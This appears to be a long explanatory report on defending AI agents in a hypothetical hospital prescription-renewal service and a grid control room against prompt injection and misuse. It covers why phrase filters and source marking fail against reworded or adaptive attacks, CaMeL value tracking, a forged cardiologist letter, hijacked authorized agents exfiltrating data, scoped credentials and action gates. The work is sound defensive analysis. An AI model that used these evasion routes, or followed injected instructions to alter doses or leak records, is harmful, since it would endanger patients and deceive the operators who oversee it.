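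Kearns's filter compared text with 55 examples of injection phrases and looked for keywords and unusual wording. It rejected only two of the 20 attack texts that he placed in clinical fields, both of which used stock phrases. It missed words that he had split into pieces and instructions that looked like clinical notes. David C warns against relying on lists of bad phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

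Training has a similar weakness if the examples are too narrow. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's work on its own models, a model trained on handwritten attacks may fail against new ones even in a familiar situation. Google trained on a much broader range of scenarios and attacks, and the resulting protection generalized better.

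In the experiments of Lee, Jang and Choi, a small model that removed suspicious instructions from users' questions cut severe harm from direct attacks on one 72-billion-parameter model from 66% to 51%. This was the lowest rate for any model with any of the defences, and still far too high for a hospital. The defences can also stop legitimate work. A medical model of similar size refused 16% of harmless questions with no added defence and 34% with a combined filter. At 400 renewals a day, that increase would send about 70 more ordinary requests to staff. Refusal rates for most other models hardly changed, so a hospital would have to measure the effect on the model it intends to use.

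An *adaptive* attacker learns about the defence, tries an attack, looks at the response and revises the attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one earlier study in which such attackers got past 12 defences and another in which they got past all eight defences tested. A defence that does well against a fixed list of attacks can therefore still be weak in real use.

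An attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly, even without learning from failed attempts. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 messages has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter stops 99%, the chance is still 18%. A hospital should therefore watch for failed attempts as well as successful ones. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right.

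### Marking the source of text

Developers can label outside text before it enters the prompt and tell the model to treat it only as information. One method, called spotlighting, puts special markers in the text. In another, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model is less likely to lose track of the request. These methods seem unlikely to prevent many legitimate tasks, because the agent keeps all its tools and can still read every document, although a model might become too reluctant to use a specialist's real recommendation.

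Marking outside text can make attacks harder, but it still relies on the model to comply. Google's researchers point out that spotlighting's inventors tested it mainly on fixed, handwritten attacks. When *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested spotlighting and repeated requests against adaptive attacks, more than 95% of the attacks succeeded against each defence. Human attackers also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on repeated requests.

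A stern instruction can even increase harm. Lee, Jang and Choi told their models to give the system's instructions priority over retrieved documents. Severe harm from poisoned documents fell from 8% to 2% in one model, but in a small medical model severe harm from direct attacks rose from 88% to 100%. Each model faced few attacks, so some of these changes may be due to chance. A hospital might reasonably use source marking because it takes little effort to add, but the agent should be safe enough without it.

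### Separating the component that reads from the one that acts

A stronger design gives outside text to a model that has no tools. This model fills in a form, and a second component, either another model or ordinary software, acts on the form without receiving the original text. An instruction in a letter may still affect what the first model writes in the form, but that model cannot send a message or prepare a prescription.

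The guarantee depends on what the form's fields accept. If they accept only a drug from a list, a number of milligrams and a yes or no, an attacker can pass on a false dose but not a new command. A free-text field called "summary" would let commands through, because the reader could copy the attacker's sentence into it and the second model would read it.

The same approach can protect private data. Frontier Model Forum describes a particularly dangerous combination of three abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted text and communicating with the outside world. The renewal agent needs all three, but no single component needs them all at once. David C recommends a related rule, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A model reading a patient's message could then request a renewal, as the patient can, but could not change a dose. Enforcing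 this rule depends on the components' identities and permissions.

Kearns's results offer some support for separation. In his new design, notes from the X-ray database reached the report writer only as another agent's structured output, and the success rate of attacks on the diagnosis through those notes fell from 48% to 20%. The clinical fields still reached the writer directly, and the success rate of attacks through them barely changed, falling from 77% to 73%. He suggests that the structured output explains the difference but did not record enough detail to confirm it. He also did not test adaptive attackers, who would probably focus on putting false values into permitted fields. One retrieved note, which claimed a verified radiology override and gave an invented ticket number, still fooled four of the five models.

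Dividing the work did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler job, and failed runs fell from 24 to 7 out of 400. Typical reports took 5 to 72 seconds longer, which is easily acceptable for a renewal. For four of the five models, they cost at most 20% more.

Important information can be lost unnoticed when the form has no field for it. If a patient mentions that she has been taking two tablets a day instead of one and the form has no place to record this, the acting component will prepare the usual renewal. A yes-or-no field for "anything a nurse should read" would help, though an attacker's text might cause the reading component to answer no.

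### Fixing the plan before the agent reads outside text

An agent normally chooses its next step after each new piece of information, so any document it reads can change what it does next. A designer can prevent this by having the agent, or a person, write the full list of tool calls before any outside text arrives. For a prescription renewal, the plan might be to find the current one, get the latest test results, look for warnings in recent letters, and then either prepare the same prescription again or refer the request to a nurse. The software then carries out only these steps.

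As long as ordinary software enforces the plan, outside text can affect the values inside a step, but no wording lets it add a step or change the order. An adaptive attacker would have to look for a planned step that already does something useful to him, such as one that takes an address from a letter.

Someone trustworthy has to write the plan. For an office assistant, the employee's own request can be the starting point. But the renewal service's requests come from patients, and someone using a stolen password could ask for a harmful plan. The hospital would have to write one plan for all renewals, or let the patient's message determine which of a few approved plans is used.

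A fixed plan prevents the agent from finishing tasks whose later steps depend on what it reads. If a letter mentions newly diagnosed kidney disease, an ordinary agent could look up more test results, but one with a fixed plan could do so only if the designer had included that branch. The more branches the hospital writes in advance, the more the agent resembles fixed automation. For routine renewals, the added security may be worth the lost flexibility, since a nurse can handle the exceptions. A fixed plan would work less well for the hypothetical grid agent, which has to respond to combinations of faults that nobody has listed.

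### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, combines a fixed plan with a record of where every value came from. A model turns the trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, labels each piece of data with its origin, and checks those origins against rules the organisation has written before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as a policy layer around the model, so it also works with a commercial model whose inner workings the hospital cannot inspect.

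Let *S*(*x*) be the set of sources that contributed to a value *x*. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *S*(*z*) = *S*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*y*), so *z* has every source that *x* or *y* had. The hospital lists the permitted sources *P* for each part of a tool call, and the interpreter allows the call only if the value *x* in each part satisfies *S*(*x*) ⊆ *P*. Suppose the only permitted source for a dose is the current signed prescription. The interpreter allows a dose of 10 mg from that prescription. If the program adds 30 mg from a letter, the letter becomes a source of the total dose, and the interpreter refuses the call.

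This gives a much firmer guarantee than detection. Frontier Model Forum calls it deterministic, because the interpreter applies the rules the same way every time and does not have to recognise an attack. If the rules and the interpreter are correct, an adaptive attacker gains nothing from better wording. The attacker can still try to supply a false value through a permitted source or look for a flaw in the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies weaknesses in the use of Python, including error handling, that make it difficult to prove where information can flow. For example, a program that stops only when a patient has a certain diagnosis could reveal the diagnosis to someone who sees that it stopped.

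CaMeL also completes fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent. Kearns reports that it solved most tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for agents facing prompt injection, with provable security but some loss of usefulness. The loss in a hospital would depend heavily on the rules. If they are strict, the interpreter will block many legitimate actions. Looser rules would block fewer, but the tracking will add little protection if they accept doses from any clinic's letters. Someone also has to update the rules as drugs, tools and document types change.

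### A letter that requests a new pharmacy and dose

In the hypothetical renewal service, a patient asks for more lisinopril, which she takes at 10 mg a day. Her chart contains a recent letter, apparently from her cardiologist, with a request that the hospital use a different pharmacy and raise the dose to 40 mg. The letter contains no hidden text. A cardiologist could easily have written it, but so could someone who wanted to divert medicines or harm the patient.

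| Design | New pharmacy | New dose |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and trained model | Probably goes through | Probably goes through |
| Source marking | May go through | May go through |
| Separate reader, with both values on the form | Goes through | Goes through |
| Separate reader, with neither value on the form | Stopped | Stopped |
| Fixed plan that takes the pharmacy from the patient's profile and the dose from the latest letter | Stopped | Goes through |
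| Fixed plan that takes the pharmacy from the profile and the dose from the current prescription | Stopped | Stopped |
| Value tracking, with letters excluded as a source for both | Stopped | Stopped |

The letter contains nothing unusual for the filter to detect, and a model that treats the letter as information may reasonably infer that the dose has changed. Separation and fixed plans work only if the designer has barred letters from supplying these two values. If the acting component accepts whatever dose is on the form, the attack still succeeds.

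Stopping the change is still not enough, because the letter may be real. If it is, an agent that ignored it and renewed the old dose would leave the patient undertreated. With value tracking, the refused call can trigger a handoff to a nurse. A separate reader or a fixed plan could do the same if it also checked whether the letter disagreed with the chart. The nurse should then phone the cardiologist on a number from the hospital's directory, since a forger would put his own number in the letter.

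If 12 of the 400 daily requests involved such a letter and each call took five minutes, the checks would take an hour a day. The hospital could reduce this time by letting specialists enter dose changes directly in its record system under their own accounts. The agent would then rely on an authenticated order instead of having to judge a letter.

### False facts in documents

An agent that never obeys an outside instruction can still act on a false statement. Suppose the patient's latest potassium and kidney test is two years old, but a different letter in her chart falsely reports normal results from last month. The letter contains no instructions, but the agent concludes from it that the patient has had her test and prepares a 90-day renewal at the usual dose, for the usual pharmacy. If her potassium is high, another three months of lisinopril could cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

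The letter could also come from a clinic that confused two patients with the same name or copied an old result under a new date, rather than from an attacker. A filter for malicious instructions would not catch either mistake. Separation and a fixed plan would not help if the plan accepts test results from letters. The value tracking that caught the new dose would pass this renewal because the dose and the pharmacy both come from approved sources.

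Language models accept false medical statements fairly often. A study in The Lancet Digital Health placed medical misinformation in three kinds of text: social-media discussions, real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and invented cases that physicians had checked. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, models accepted the neutrally worded misinformation 32% of the time. One altered discharge note recommended cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and several models failed to flag this as unsafe.

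HealthExec puts the study's size at 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The 32% is an average over very different kinds of text, so it doesn't predict how often a renewal agent would accept a false claim in a letter. False advice may also be easier to catch than a false test result, because a model's training can help it reject the claim that milk stops bleeding but doesn't tell it an individual patient's potassium level.

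Some researchers hope models will learn to notice doubtful statements. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, which concerns an earlier study, the health system's chief AI officer calls for tools that can spot dubious input and keep people involved. Such tools would help with claims that contradict medical knowledge, but to catch a plausible but false test result, the agent needs to compare the letter with another source.

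The grid agent has the same problem with equipment records. In Xia's simulation, the agents approved unsafe requests when a record listed equipment on the wrong one of the grid's three electrical phases. The record contained no instructions, and a clerk could have entered the wrong phase by mistake years before anyone installed an agent.

The hospital can apply source rules to the facts that justify an action as well as to the action itself. For lisinopril, it might require that potassium and kidney results come from the laboratory's system. If a letter reported a normal test, the agent would request the original result and could prepare only a 30-day renewal until it arrived. Kearns proposes something similar for diagnoses. Ordinary software would copy the values from trusted tools into the report after the model had finished writing, so that injected text could not alter them. He has not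 tested this, and it would not help if the laboratory's own data were wrong. Catching such errors requires checking the data against fixed limits and other measurements.

The hospital can't practically verify every statement in a chart, but it can treat reassuring statements differently from worrying ones. If a message or letter mentions fainting, pregnancy or a new kidney problem, the agent can refer the case to a nurse without first confirming that it is true. If the text gives a reason to be less careful, such as a normal test result or a specialist's approval, the agent should need confirmation from an approved source. An attacker could invent symptoms to create unnecessary work for nurses. At 400 requests a day, staff would probably notice a sudden rise in referrals, and the resulting delays would usually do less harm than a wrong prescription.

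## Giving the agent its own identity and limited permissions

Some attacks will get past every defence against outside text, and an agent can make mistakes without being attacked. In either case, the damage depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do.

### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use an employee's login. The hypothetical renewal agent might use the account of a physician who can open all 200,000 charts, order opioids and sign prescriptions. She needs those rights for her own work, but the agent needs almost none of them to prepare a lisinopril renewal. An engineer's login would let the grid agent open breakers, even though its job is only to propose switching.

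Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents often run on the credentials of the employee who built them. The evidence comes from customers of the security vendor Nudge Security across many industries. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. Their security staff therefore have several sets of permissions to check.

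A borrowed login also makes the logs misleading, because the agent's actions are recorded under the employee's name. If a physician's account opens 300 charts overnight, an investigator can't tell whether she did it, her agent did it or a thief had her password. Alarms become less useful too. Opening 400 charts a day is normal for the agent but suspicious for a physician, so an alarm set to allow the agent's activity would also miss the thief.

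Access can outlast the reason for it, as the old invitation did with the Ontario meeting bot. Markovic notes that an agent may keep its access after its creator changes jobs. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole access tokens, which software uses instead of a password. Customers had granted these tokens to an AI chat tool, and the attackers used them to take data from hundreds of companies.

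### Six limits on access

A hospital or utility can replace the borrowed login with much narrower access. ASD's ACSC recommends most of these steps.

1. Give the agent its own identity. It gets an account and a cryptographic key that no person or other agent shares. The owner keeps a register of approved agents, and other systems refuse any agent that is not on it. Each log entry names the agent and the request it was handling.
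2. Issue a credential for one task. When a patient asks for a renewal, a credential service gives the agent a token that opens only her chart and expires after ten minutes.
3. Check permission at every call. A system that checks only at the start of a session will keep accepting calls after someone has withdrawn the agent's rights.
4. Separate reading from writing. The component that reads letters and the one that prepares prescriptions get different credentials, so neither can do the other's job.
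5. Limit outgoing connections. The network lets the agent reach the record system, the AI model and a few other named destinations, and blocks everything else. OpenAI's agent could not have reached the Medicare portal under such a rule.
6. Keep the agent from changing its own rights. It cannot create accounts, edit permissions or alter its logs. It can pass rights to another agent only with approval, and that grant expires and leaves a record.

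The credential service should take the patient's identity from her login to the hospital's website. If the agent could name the patient itself, an injected instruction could make it request one patient's chart after another, and each credential would look valid.

### Permissions in health record interfaces

Many electronic health records already have an interface, SMART on FHIR, that can enforce some of the limits on an agent's permissions. FHIR is a standard for exchanging health data as separate types of record, such as a test result or a medication request. SMART adds permissions to it using OAuth, the protocol behind the screens where people approve an app's access to their account. The app requests permissions called scopes, and the record system issues a token for the scopes it has approved.

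In the scope `patient/Observation.rs`, `patient` limits access to one patient, `Observation` is the type of record, and `rs` allows reading and searching. The letters `c`, `u` and `d` stand for create, update and delete. The renewal agent would need only a few scopes.

| Step | Scope | Component that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the current prescription | `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | Reader |
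| Get potassium and kidney results | `patient/Observation.rs` | Reader |
| Look for warnings in letters | `patient/DocumentReference.rs` | Reader |
| Prepare the renewal | `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | Writer |

The `patient` scopes normally rely on a person signing in, with one chart selected. Software that runs unattended usually gets `system` scopes, which can cover every patient in the record system. The standard recommends that tokens for such software last five minutes, but an attacker could still copy many charts in that time. The hospital would probably have to put its credential service between the agent and the record system, where it could refuse any call about a patient other than the one the agent is working on.

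Scopes also put few limits on what a record contains. The scope for preparing a renewal lets the agent create a medication request for any drug at any dose, and in FHIR that request can be a draft or an active order. If a prescriber is supposed to sign every renewal, the hospital needs a tool that can create only drafts. Record systems vary more in what they let outside software write than in what they let it read, so a hospital should test draft creation before it buys an agent.

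### How many records a stolen credential exposes

A standing credential for every chart exposes 200,000 records until someone revokes it. Suppose instead that the 400 daily requests arrive evenly over ten hours, and that the agent gets a separate ten-minute credential for each patient. The average number of live credentials, *L*, is the arrival rate λ multiplied by the lifetime *W*:

*L* = λ*W* = 40 per hour × 1/6 hour ≈ 6.7

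A thief who copied all the agent's credentials at one moment could open about seven charts, while the standing credential would open roughly 30,000 times as many.

| Credential | Average number of charts exposed at one moment |
|---|---|
| Standing, for every chart | 200,000 |
| One for all of a day's patients | 400 |
| Single patient, valid for an hour | 40 |
| Single patient, valid for ten minutes | 7 |
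| Single patient, cancelled when the task ends after two minutes | 1 or 2 |

The number of live credentials rises above the average in busy periods. If 120 requests arrived in an hour, about 20 credentials would be live at once. But if the lifetime is very short, a credential can expire halfway through a slow task and leave a renewal unfinished.

If the thief keeps control of the agent, he can also collect each new credential as it arrives. After *t* hours he has had access to about 7 + 40*t* charts, which is about 87 after two hours and nearly all 400 by the end of the day. He keeps whatever he has copied even after the credentials expire. Short-lived credentials therefore work best alongside monitoring that can catch him within an hour or two. With a standing credential, he might copy most of the records before anyone could react.

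### What limited permissions do not prevent

An attacker who takes over the credential service can issue credentials for any patient, which puts all 200,000 records at risk again. The service is easier to protect than the agent because it is a small, conventional program that never processes letters or messages. The record system can also limit how many charts the service opens. At 60 an hour, copying all 200,000 would take about 139 days. This limit has to be in the record system because an attacker who controlled the credential service could remove any limit set in the service itself.

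Permissions also do little to prevent misuse within a valid task. The forged cardiologist's letter asked for 40 mg of lisinopril instead of 10 mg. An agent that followed it would open the right patient's chart with a live credential and use an approved tool, so it would pass every permission check. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call an agent misused this way a "hijacked authorized agent". They point out that stolen data can even leave through the agent's encrypted connection to its AI model, which the network has to allow.

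Their proposed defence, designed for supercomputers, monitors the files an agent opens, the tools it uses, its connections and the amount of data it sends. It compares these with limits set for the task and can slow or stop the agent. It detected all four types of attack they tried, typically in under a second. The task limits alone caught 75%, and detecting the rest required patterns from known attacks. Similar monitoring in a hospital could detect an agent sending far more text than a renewal needs. It would be much less likely to detect a wrong dose, because preparing 40 mg involves the same files and tools as preparing 10 mg.

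### Sending data out of the control room

A utility can deny the grid agent any route into its OT network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, explains how to limit access on such networks. Zero trust means checking each request for access, even from inside the network, and assuming that an intruder has already got in. The guide describes traffic on OT networks as mainly one-way, with control systems sending data out and accepting few inward connections. A data diode, a hardware device that carries data in only one direction, can enforce this.

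In the hypothetical control room, the control system would send breaker positions and line loadings through a diode to a separate server. The agent would read this copy, run its simulations there and show its proposals on a separate screen. An operator who agreed with a proposal would enter the commands at the control system's console. Someone who took over the agent could still display a dangerous proposal but could not open a breaker.

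This arrangement makes the agent less flexible, because it can't request readings that the control system doesn't already send. It could also work from old data if the feed stopped. The screen should show the time of the latest readings, and the software should withhold proposals once those readings are too old. For switching, readings might be too old within seconds.

CISA advises utilities to keep the login systems of their business and OT networks separate, since an intruder could use credentials stolen from one to enter the other. An agent's business account should therefore not work on the OT network. If a vendor needs to reach OT equipment for maintenance, the guide recommends a jump host, a closely monitored computer that all remote access must go through. It also recommends granting access only when needed and for a limited time, as many operators already do.

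Strict access rules can cause an accident if they lock out an operator during an emergency. The guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that expire quickly and that the utility audits closely. The grid agent should never have one of these accounts, because they exist to bypass the normal limits.

### Nine agents at a health technology company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes security for nine AI agents in production at a health technology company that serves hospital networks. Maiti is vice-president of trust at the company, Commure, and also runs the security firm nFactor, so the results are self-reported. The agents connected to services such as GitHub and Slack, which suggests that they did software and operations work rather than treating patients.

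The paper identifies six threats and proposes four main controls, along with an automated audit.

| Threat | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | One agent's start-up file contained 12 keys | A separate program holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests |
| Misuse of commands | An agent runs commands for a stranger | A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the machine |
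| Data sent outside | An agent sends query results to an attacker | The network allows only listed destinations |
| Injected or impersonated instructions | Someone copies the owner's display name | Software labels the true sender and marks outside text |
| Excessive database access | An agent returns other patients' data | None of the four controls limits which patients' rows a query returns |
| Inconsistent machines | One machine misses a security fix | An audit agent compares the machines |

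The gap in database controls would matter most for the renewal agent. Maiti recognises that databases need limits on rows and columns, but the controls mainly restrict where data can go after the agent has retrieved it. A hospital would also need credentials that each give access to only one patient's records. The separate program that holds the keys is more directly useful, because an agent that never holds a key cannot reveal it. A hijacked agent could still send harmful requests through that program, so the program must also limit what it forwards.

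The measured results come mainly from one audit on 11 March 2026. The audit agent found four high-severity problems on three machines, all involving exposed credentials, and corrected them the same day. Four medium-severity problems remained open. The other six machines had no findings above low severity. The audit is good evidence that exposed credentials are easy to find and fix, but it doesn't show how well the agents would withstand an attack.

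Maiti describes the work as a 90-day deployment, although the dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March, about five weeks. Maiti also calls the full four-control design a "migration target", so the company had apparently not finished installing it. The claim that the design covers nine of 11 documented attack patterns comes from matching controls to earlier cases on paper. One of the nine was a case of agents helping each other, which needed no defence. The paper gives no attack success rates before and after the changes.

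The audit agent is also a risk. It can log in to all nine machines, so an attacker would gain more by taking it over than by taking over any other agent. The company keeps a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. Maiti suggests separating the program that finds problems from the one that fixes them, or using a scanner that is not an AI agent. A conventional scanner seems the better choice, since looking for exposed keys and wrong file permissions rarely requires a language model.

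### Recovery after an agent exposes administrator credentials

An administrator's credential is much more dangerous than a patient-specific one because whoever holds it can create accounts and change other people's rights. An attacker who has used an administrator's credential may have created several new accounts, so changing the stolen password isn't enough. The organisation has to work out which accounts and permissions are genuine, and it may have to restore the whole login system from a backup.

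Semperis surveyed 1,100 organisations in eight countries for *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era*. Only 32% were very confident that they could fully regain control if an agent exposed administrator credentials to an attacker. The figure was 27% in healthcare and 25% among utilities. The utility figure may rest on very few answers, since the published percentages for that group would all fit a sample of 12.

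Semperis sells protection and recovery for login systems, so, like Imprivata, it benefits from alarming results. The research firm Censuswide carried out the survey in early 2026. The question measured confidence rather than ability, and someone who was fairly confident would have been grouped with those who had no plan. A hospital could learn more from a practice recovery, in which staff restore a copy of the login system and time how long it takes until clinicians can sign in.

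In the same survey, 65% of organisations said they fully register, authenticate and authorise their AI identities, and 6% did not track them at all. Organisations that don't track them would have trouble even listing the accounts to shut down. The renewal agent should never have an administrator's credential. An agent that resets passwords should have one only if its tool excludes administrators' accounts.

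### Old equipment and upkeep

Much of the equipment in a utility cannot check detailed permissions. CISA says that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so an old controller may execute any correctly formatted command that reaches it. Operators at some sites also share accounts, so the account used doesn't identify who did what. The utility has to protect such equipment externally, with firewalls, a jump host, monitoring and locked doors. These measures can keep the agent away from a controller, but they are less suited to letting it read one value while preventing it from changing another. The guide recommends buying equipment with better access controls as the old equipment is replaced, but replacement can take decades.

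Hospitals and utilities also need staff to maintain the permissions. According to SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026), 92% of organisations fail to change the credentials of software accounts every 90 days. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* attributes this largely to fear that a change will break a service. Staff who struggle to replace credentials four times a year could not issue 400 a day by hand, so issuing them has to be automated. The agent then depends on the credential service, and if that service fails, the agent can do almost nothing after ten minutes. A hospital can tolerate a short queue of renewals, but making an operator's access to a breaker depend on the same service would be dangerous.

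Lists of permitted destinations also need updating when a vendor changes its network addresses, and new tools need new permissions. A product director at Semperis warns that agents may exist for only 30 seconds and can expand a staff directory to hundreds of times its size. The renewal service can avoid this by keeping one permanent identity for the agent and issuing temporary credentials under it.

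A small hospital may be unable to run its own credential service, but it could still give the agent a separate account that cannot sign prescriptions. It could also block outgoing connections that are not on an approved list and have the record system stop the account after it opens 500 charts in a day. Even if the agent had a standing credential, someone who stole it could then open at most 500 charts a day instead of 200,000.

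## Checking each action against fixed limits

Permissions determine which tools an agent may use and on whose records, but whether a particular action is safe depends on the circumstances. A utility may let an operator open a certain power line at any hour. Opening it at night, when demand is low, might affect nobody, but opening it on a hot afternoon could overload the line beside it. Similarly, a physician authorized to prescribe methotrexate can still prescribe a fatal dose. Catching these errors requires checking what each action would do.

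### How an action gate decides

An agent behind an action gate can only propose actions. It fills in a structured command, such as "open line 12" or "methotrexate, 15 mg, once a week, for 12 weeks". The gate is a separate, conventional program. It checks that the command has the right format and names real equipment or a real drug. It then predicts the result and compares it with a list of limits. If the result meets every limit, the gate passes the command on. Otherwise, it blocks the command and returns the limits that the action would have broken. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it cannot bypass the gate.

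Engineers call the collection of acceptable results the safe set. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, defines one for a power grid. If *x* is the state of the grid (its connections, generation and demand), the safe set is

*S* = { *x* : *C*(*x*) = 1; |*f*ₖ(*x*)| ≤ *F*ₖ for every line *k*; *a*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every generator *i*; *L*(*x*) ≤ *M* }

A state *x* is safe if it meets all of these conditions. The grid must be in one connected piece and the power-flow calculation must have a solution, which is written *C*(*x*) = 1. The flow *f*ₖ on each line *k* must not exceed the line's rating *F*ₖ, the most power it can safely carry. Each generator *i* must produce an amount *p*ᵢ between its minimum *a*ᵢ and its maximum *b*ᵢ. The demand *L* that operators have cut off must not exceed *M*, the most the utility's rules allow, with a separate limit for critical customers.

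If *N*(*x*, *a*) is the predicted state after action *a*, the gate applies the rule

*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is a valid command and *N*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*, and 0 otherwise

and releases the action only when *G* = 1. The rule takes no account of what the agent read or why it made the proposal. An injected instruction can therefore succeed only if the action it calls for lies inside the safe set.

Rafy proves that no released action can take the grid out of the safe set if every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the prediction is exact. A utility can meet the first two conditions with wiring and credentials. But the prediction is never quite exact, and its errors cause most of the problems with gates.

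### A grid with three nodes

Suppose a small grid has three nodes, with an identical line between each pair. A power station at node 1 sends 90 MW to a town at node 3. The power can flow directly or through node 2. The route through node 2 has two lines and impedes the flow twice as much, so it carries 30 MW while the direct line carries 60 MW.

Software reaches the same answer through voltage angles, which measure how far the alternating voltage at one node runs ahead of the voltage at another. DC power flow, the simplified calculation in Rafy's gate, ignores voltage levels and losses and makes the flow on each line proportional to the difference in angle between its ends. Set the angle at node 3 to zero, and choose units so that a difference of 1 moves 1 MW. Node 2 neither produces nor uses power, so whatever enters it must leave:

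θ₁ − θ₂ = θ₂, which gives θ₂ = θ₁/2

The two lines leaving node 1 must together carry 90 MW:

(θ₁ − θ₂) + θ₁ = 90, which gives θ₁ = 60 and θ₂ = 30

The direct line therefore carries 60 − 0 = 60 MW, and the line from node 1 to node 2 carries 60 − 30 = 30 MW.

The direct line has a rating of 80 MW. The hypothetical grid agent proposes opening the line from node 1 to node 2 for maintenance. The gate removes that line from its model and repeats the calculation. All 90 MW would flow on the direct line, 10 MW above its rating, so the gate refuses the command. If the station had been sending 75 MW, the flow on the direct line would have risen from 50 MW to 75 MW and the gate would have allowed the same command. The agent could use the reason for the refusal to propose moving 10 MW of generation from node 1 to a plant near the town before opening the line.

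The original state is fragile because if lightning disconnected the line from node 1 to node 2, the direct line would also carry 90 MW. Grid operators therefore generally plan for the loss of any single line or generator, a practice known as the N−1 rule. A safe set that included this rule would limit the transfer to 80 MW. Rafy's safe set omits it, so it would accept a transfer of 90 MW.

A medication gate can work similarly. Suppose the hypothetical renewal agent misreads a note and proposes 15 mg of methotrexate every day for a patient with arthritis, who should take it once a week. The drug is on her list, 15 mg is an ordinary single dose, and the agent has permission to prepare her renewal, so each detail looks normal on its own. The gate calculates the weekly total, 7 × 15 = 105 mg, and blocks the renewal because it exceeds a limit of, say, 25 mg. The rule must also account for the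 diagnosis, because some cancer treatments give methotrexate on several days in a row. A hospital could avoid this complication by letting the agent renew methotrexate only for arthritis.

### Independent safety systems in industrial plants

Industrial plants have long backed up complicated controllers with simple protection systems. An ordinary controller might hold a tank at 10 bar, while a separate safety instrumented system, with its own pressure sensor, logic and valve, shuts off the inflow at 15 bar whatever the controller is doing. Protective relays do a similar job on the power grid.

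A safety system of this kind responds to what its sensor measures, so it works even when the tank heats up without anyone giving a command. An action gate works only when an agent proposes something, and it depends on a prediction. The gate also often reads the same database as the agent, while the safety system has its own sensor. A utility should therefore keep every relay it has and treat the gate as an addition.

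Independence is hard to achieve even with separate equipment. Xia notes that safety standards such as IEC 61508 require diversity and independence to address common-cause failure. Xia also cites a 1986 experiment which found that programs written by separate teams failed together more often than chance would predict. Even if a different team writes the gate, it is still likely to share some of the agent's mistakes, especially if both teams worked from the same description of the grid.

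Refusing an action can also be less safe than allowing it. Suppose the station in the three-node grid is sending 135 MW, and the direct line is overloaded at its current load of 90 MW. The agent proposes cutting the transfer to 126 MW, which would lower the line's load to 84 MW. A strict gate would refuse because the result is still outside the safe set, and the line would stay at 90 MW.

Control engineers deal with this problem by adding a backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a Simplex filter, which predicts the next state under the main controller's command. If that state is safe, the filter passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the backup controller's command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a more demanding version, which simulates the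 backup controller from the predicted state and checks that it could still reach a known safe region without breaking a limit on the way. An action that is harmless now but would leave the backup controller unable to do this fails the test. Rafy's gate has no backup controller of its own, so it does nothing and passes the problem to an operator or a separately certified controller. This is reasonable only if one of them can respond in time.

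### Research agents that leave the calculation to solvers

A gate needs a trustworthy prediction, but a language model can produce a plausible number without calculating anything. Most research agents for power grids therefore leave the arithmetic to a solver, a conventional program for power-flow equations. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a design for transmission operators' control rooms, requires this. The LLM may choose tools, fill in their inputs and explain the results, while conventional software does every calculation, checks the limits and makes any change.

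GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, lets engineers ask for grid studies in ordinary language. An LLM plans the study, a solver called PandaPower runs it, and the LLM explains the result. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a standard 118-node test network. All six found the cheapest safe generator settings every time. The models also had to name the five lines whose loss would do the most damage. Although all six could use the same solver, they did not all reach the same conclusion. Five chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini chose a slightly different set and reported 165%.

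In an example from the paper that shows a different weakness, GridMind reported 4,242 MW of demand on the 118-node network but only 3,868 MW of generation, even though generation must cover both demand and losses. The software still gave the solution a quality score of 7.2 out of 10. The LLM's output noted the gap of about 374 MW and listed possible causes. An engineer reading the study could investigate these, but a gate that relied on the same solution would need a fixed rule to reject it.

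*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans repairs to a power grid when a voltage is outside its permitted range, a line is overloaded or a node is disconnected. One LLM-based component plans a repair by opening or closing switches, placing batteries or reducing demand. Another applies the plan to a copy of the network, and a third uses a solver to check whether the problem has gone and whether a new one has appeared. If the plan has made things worse, the software restores the copy and tries again.

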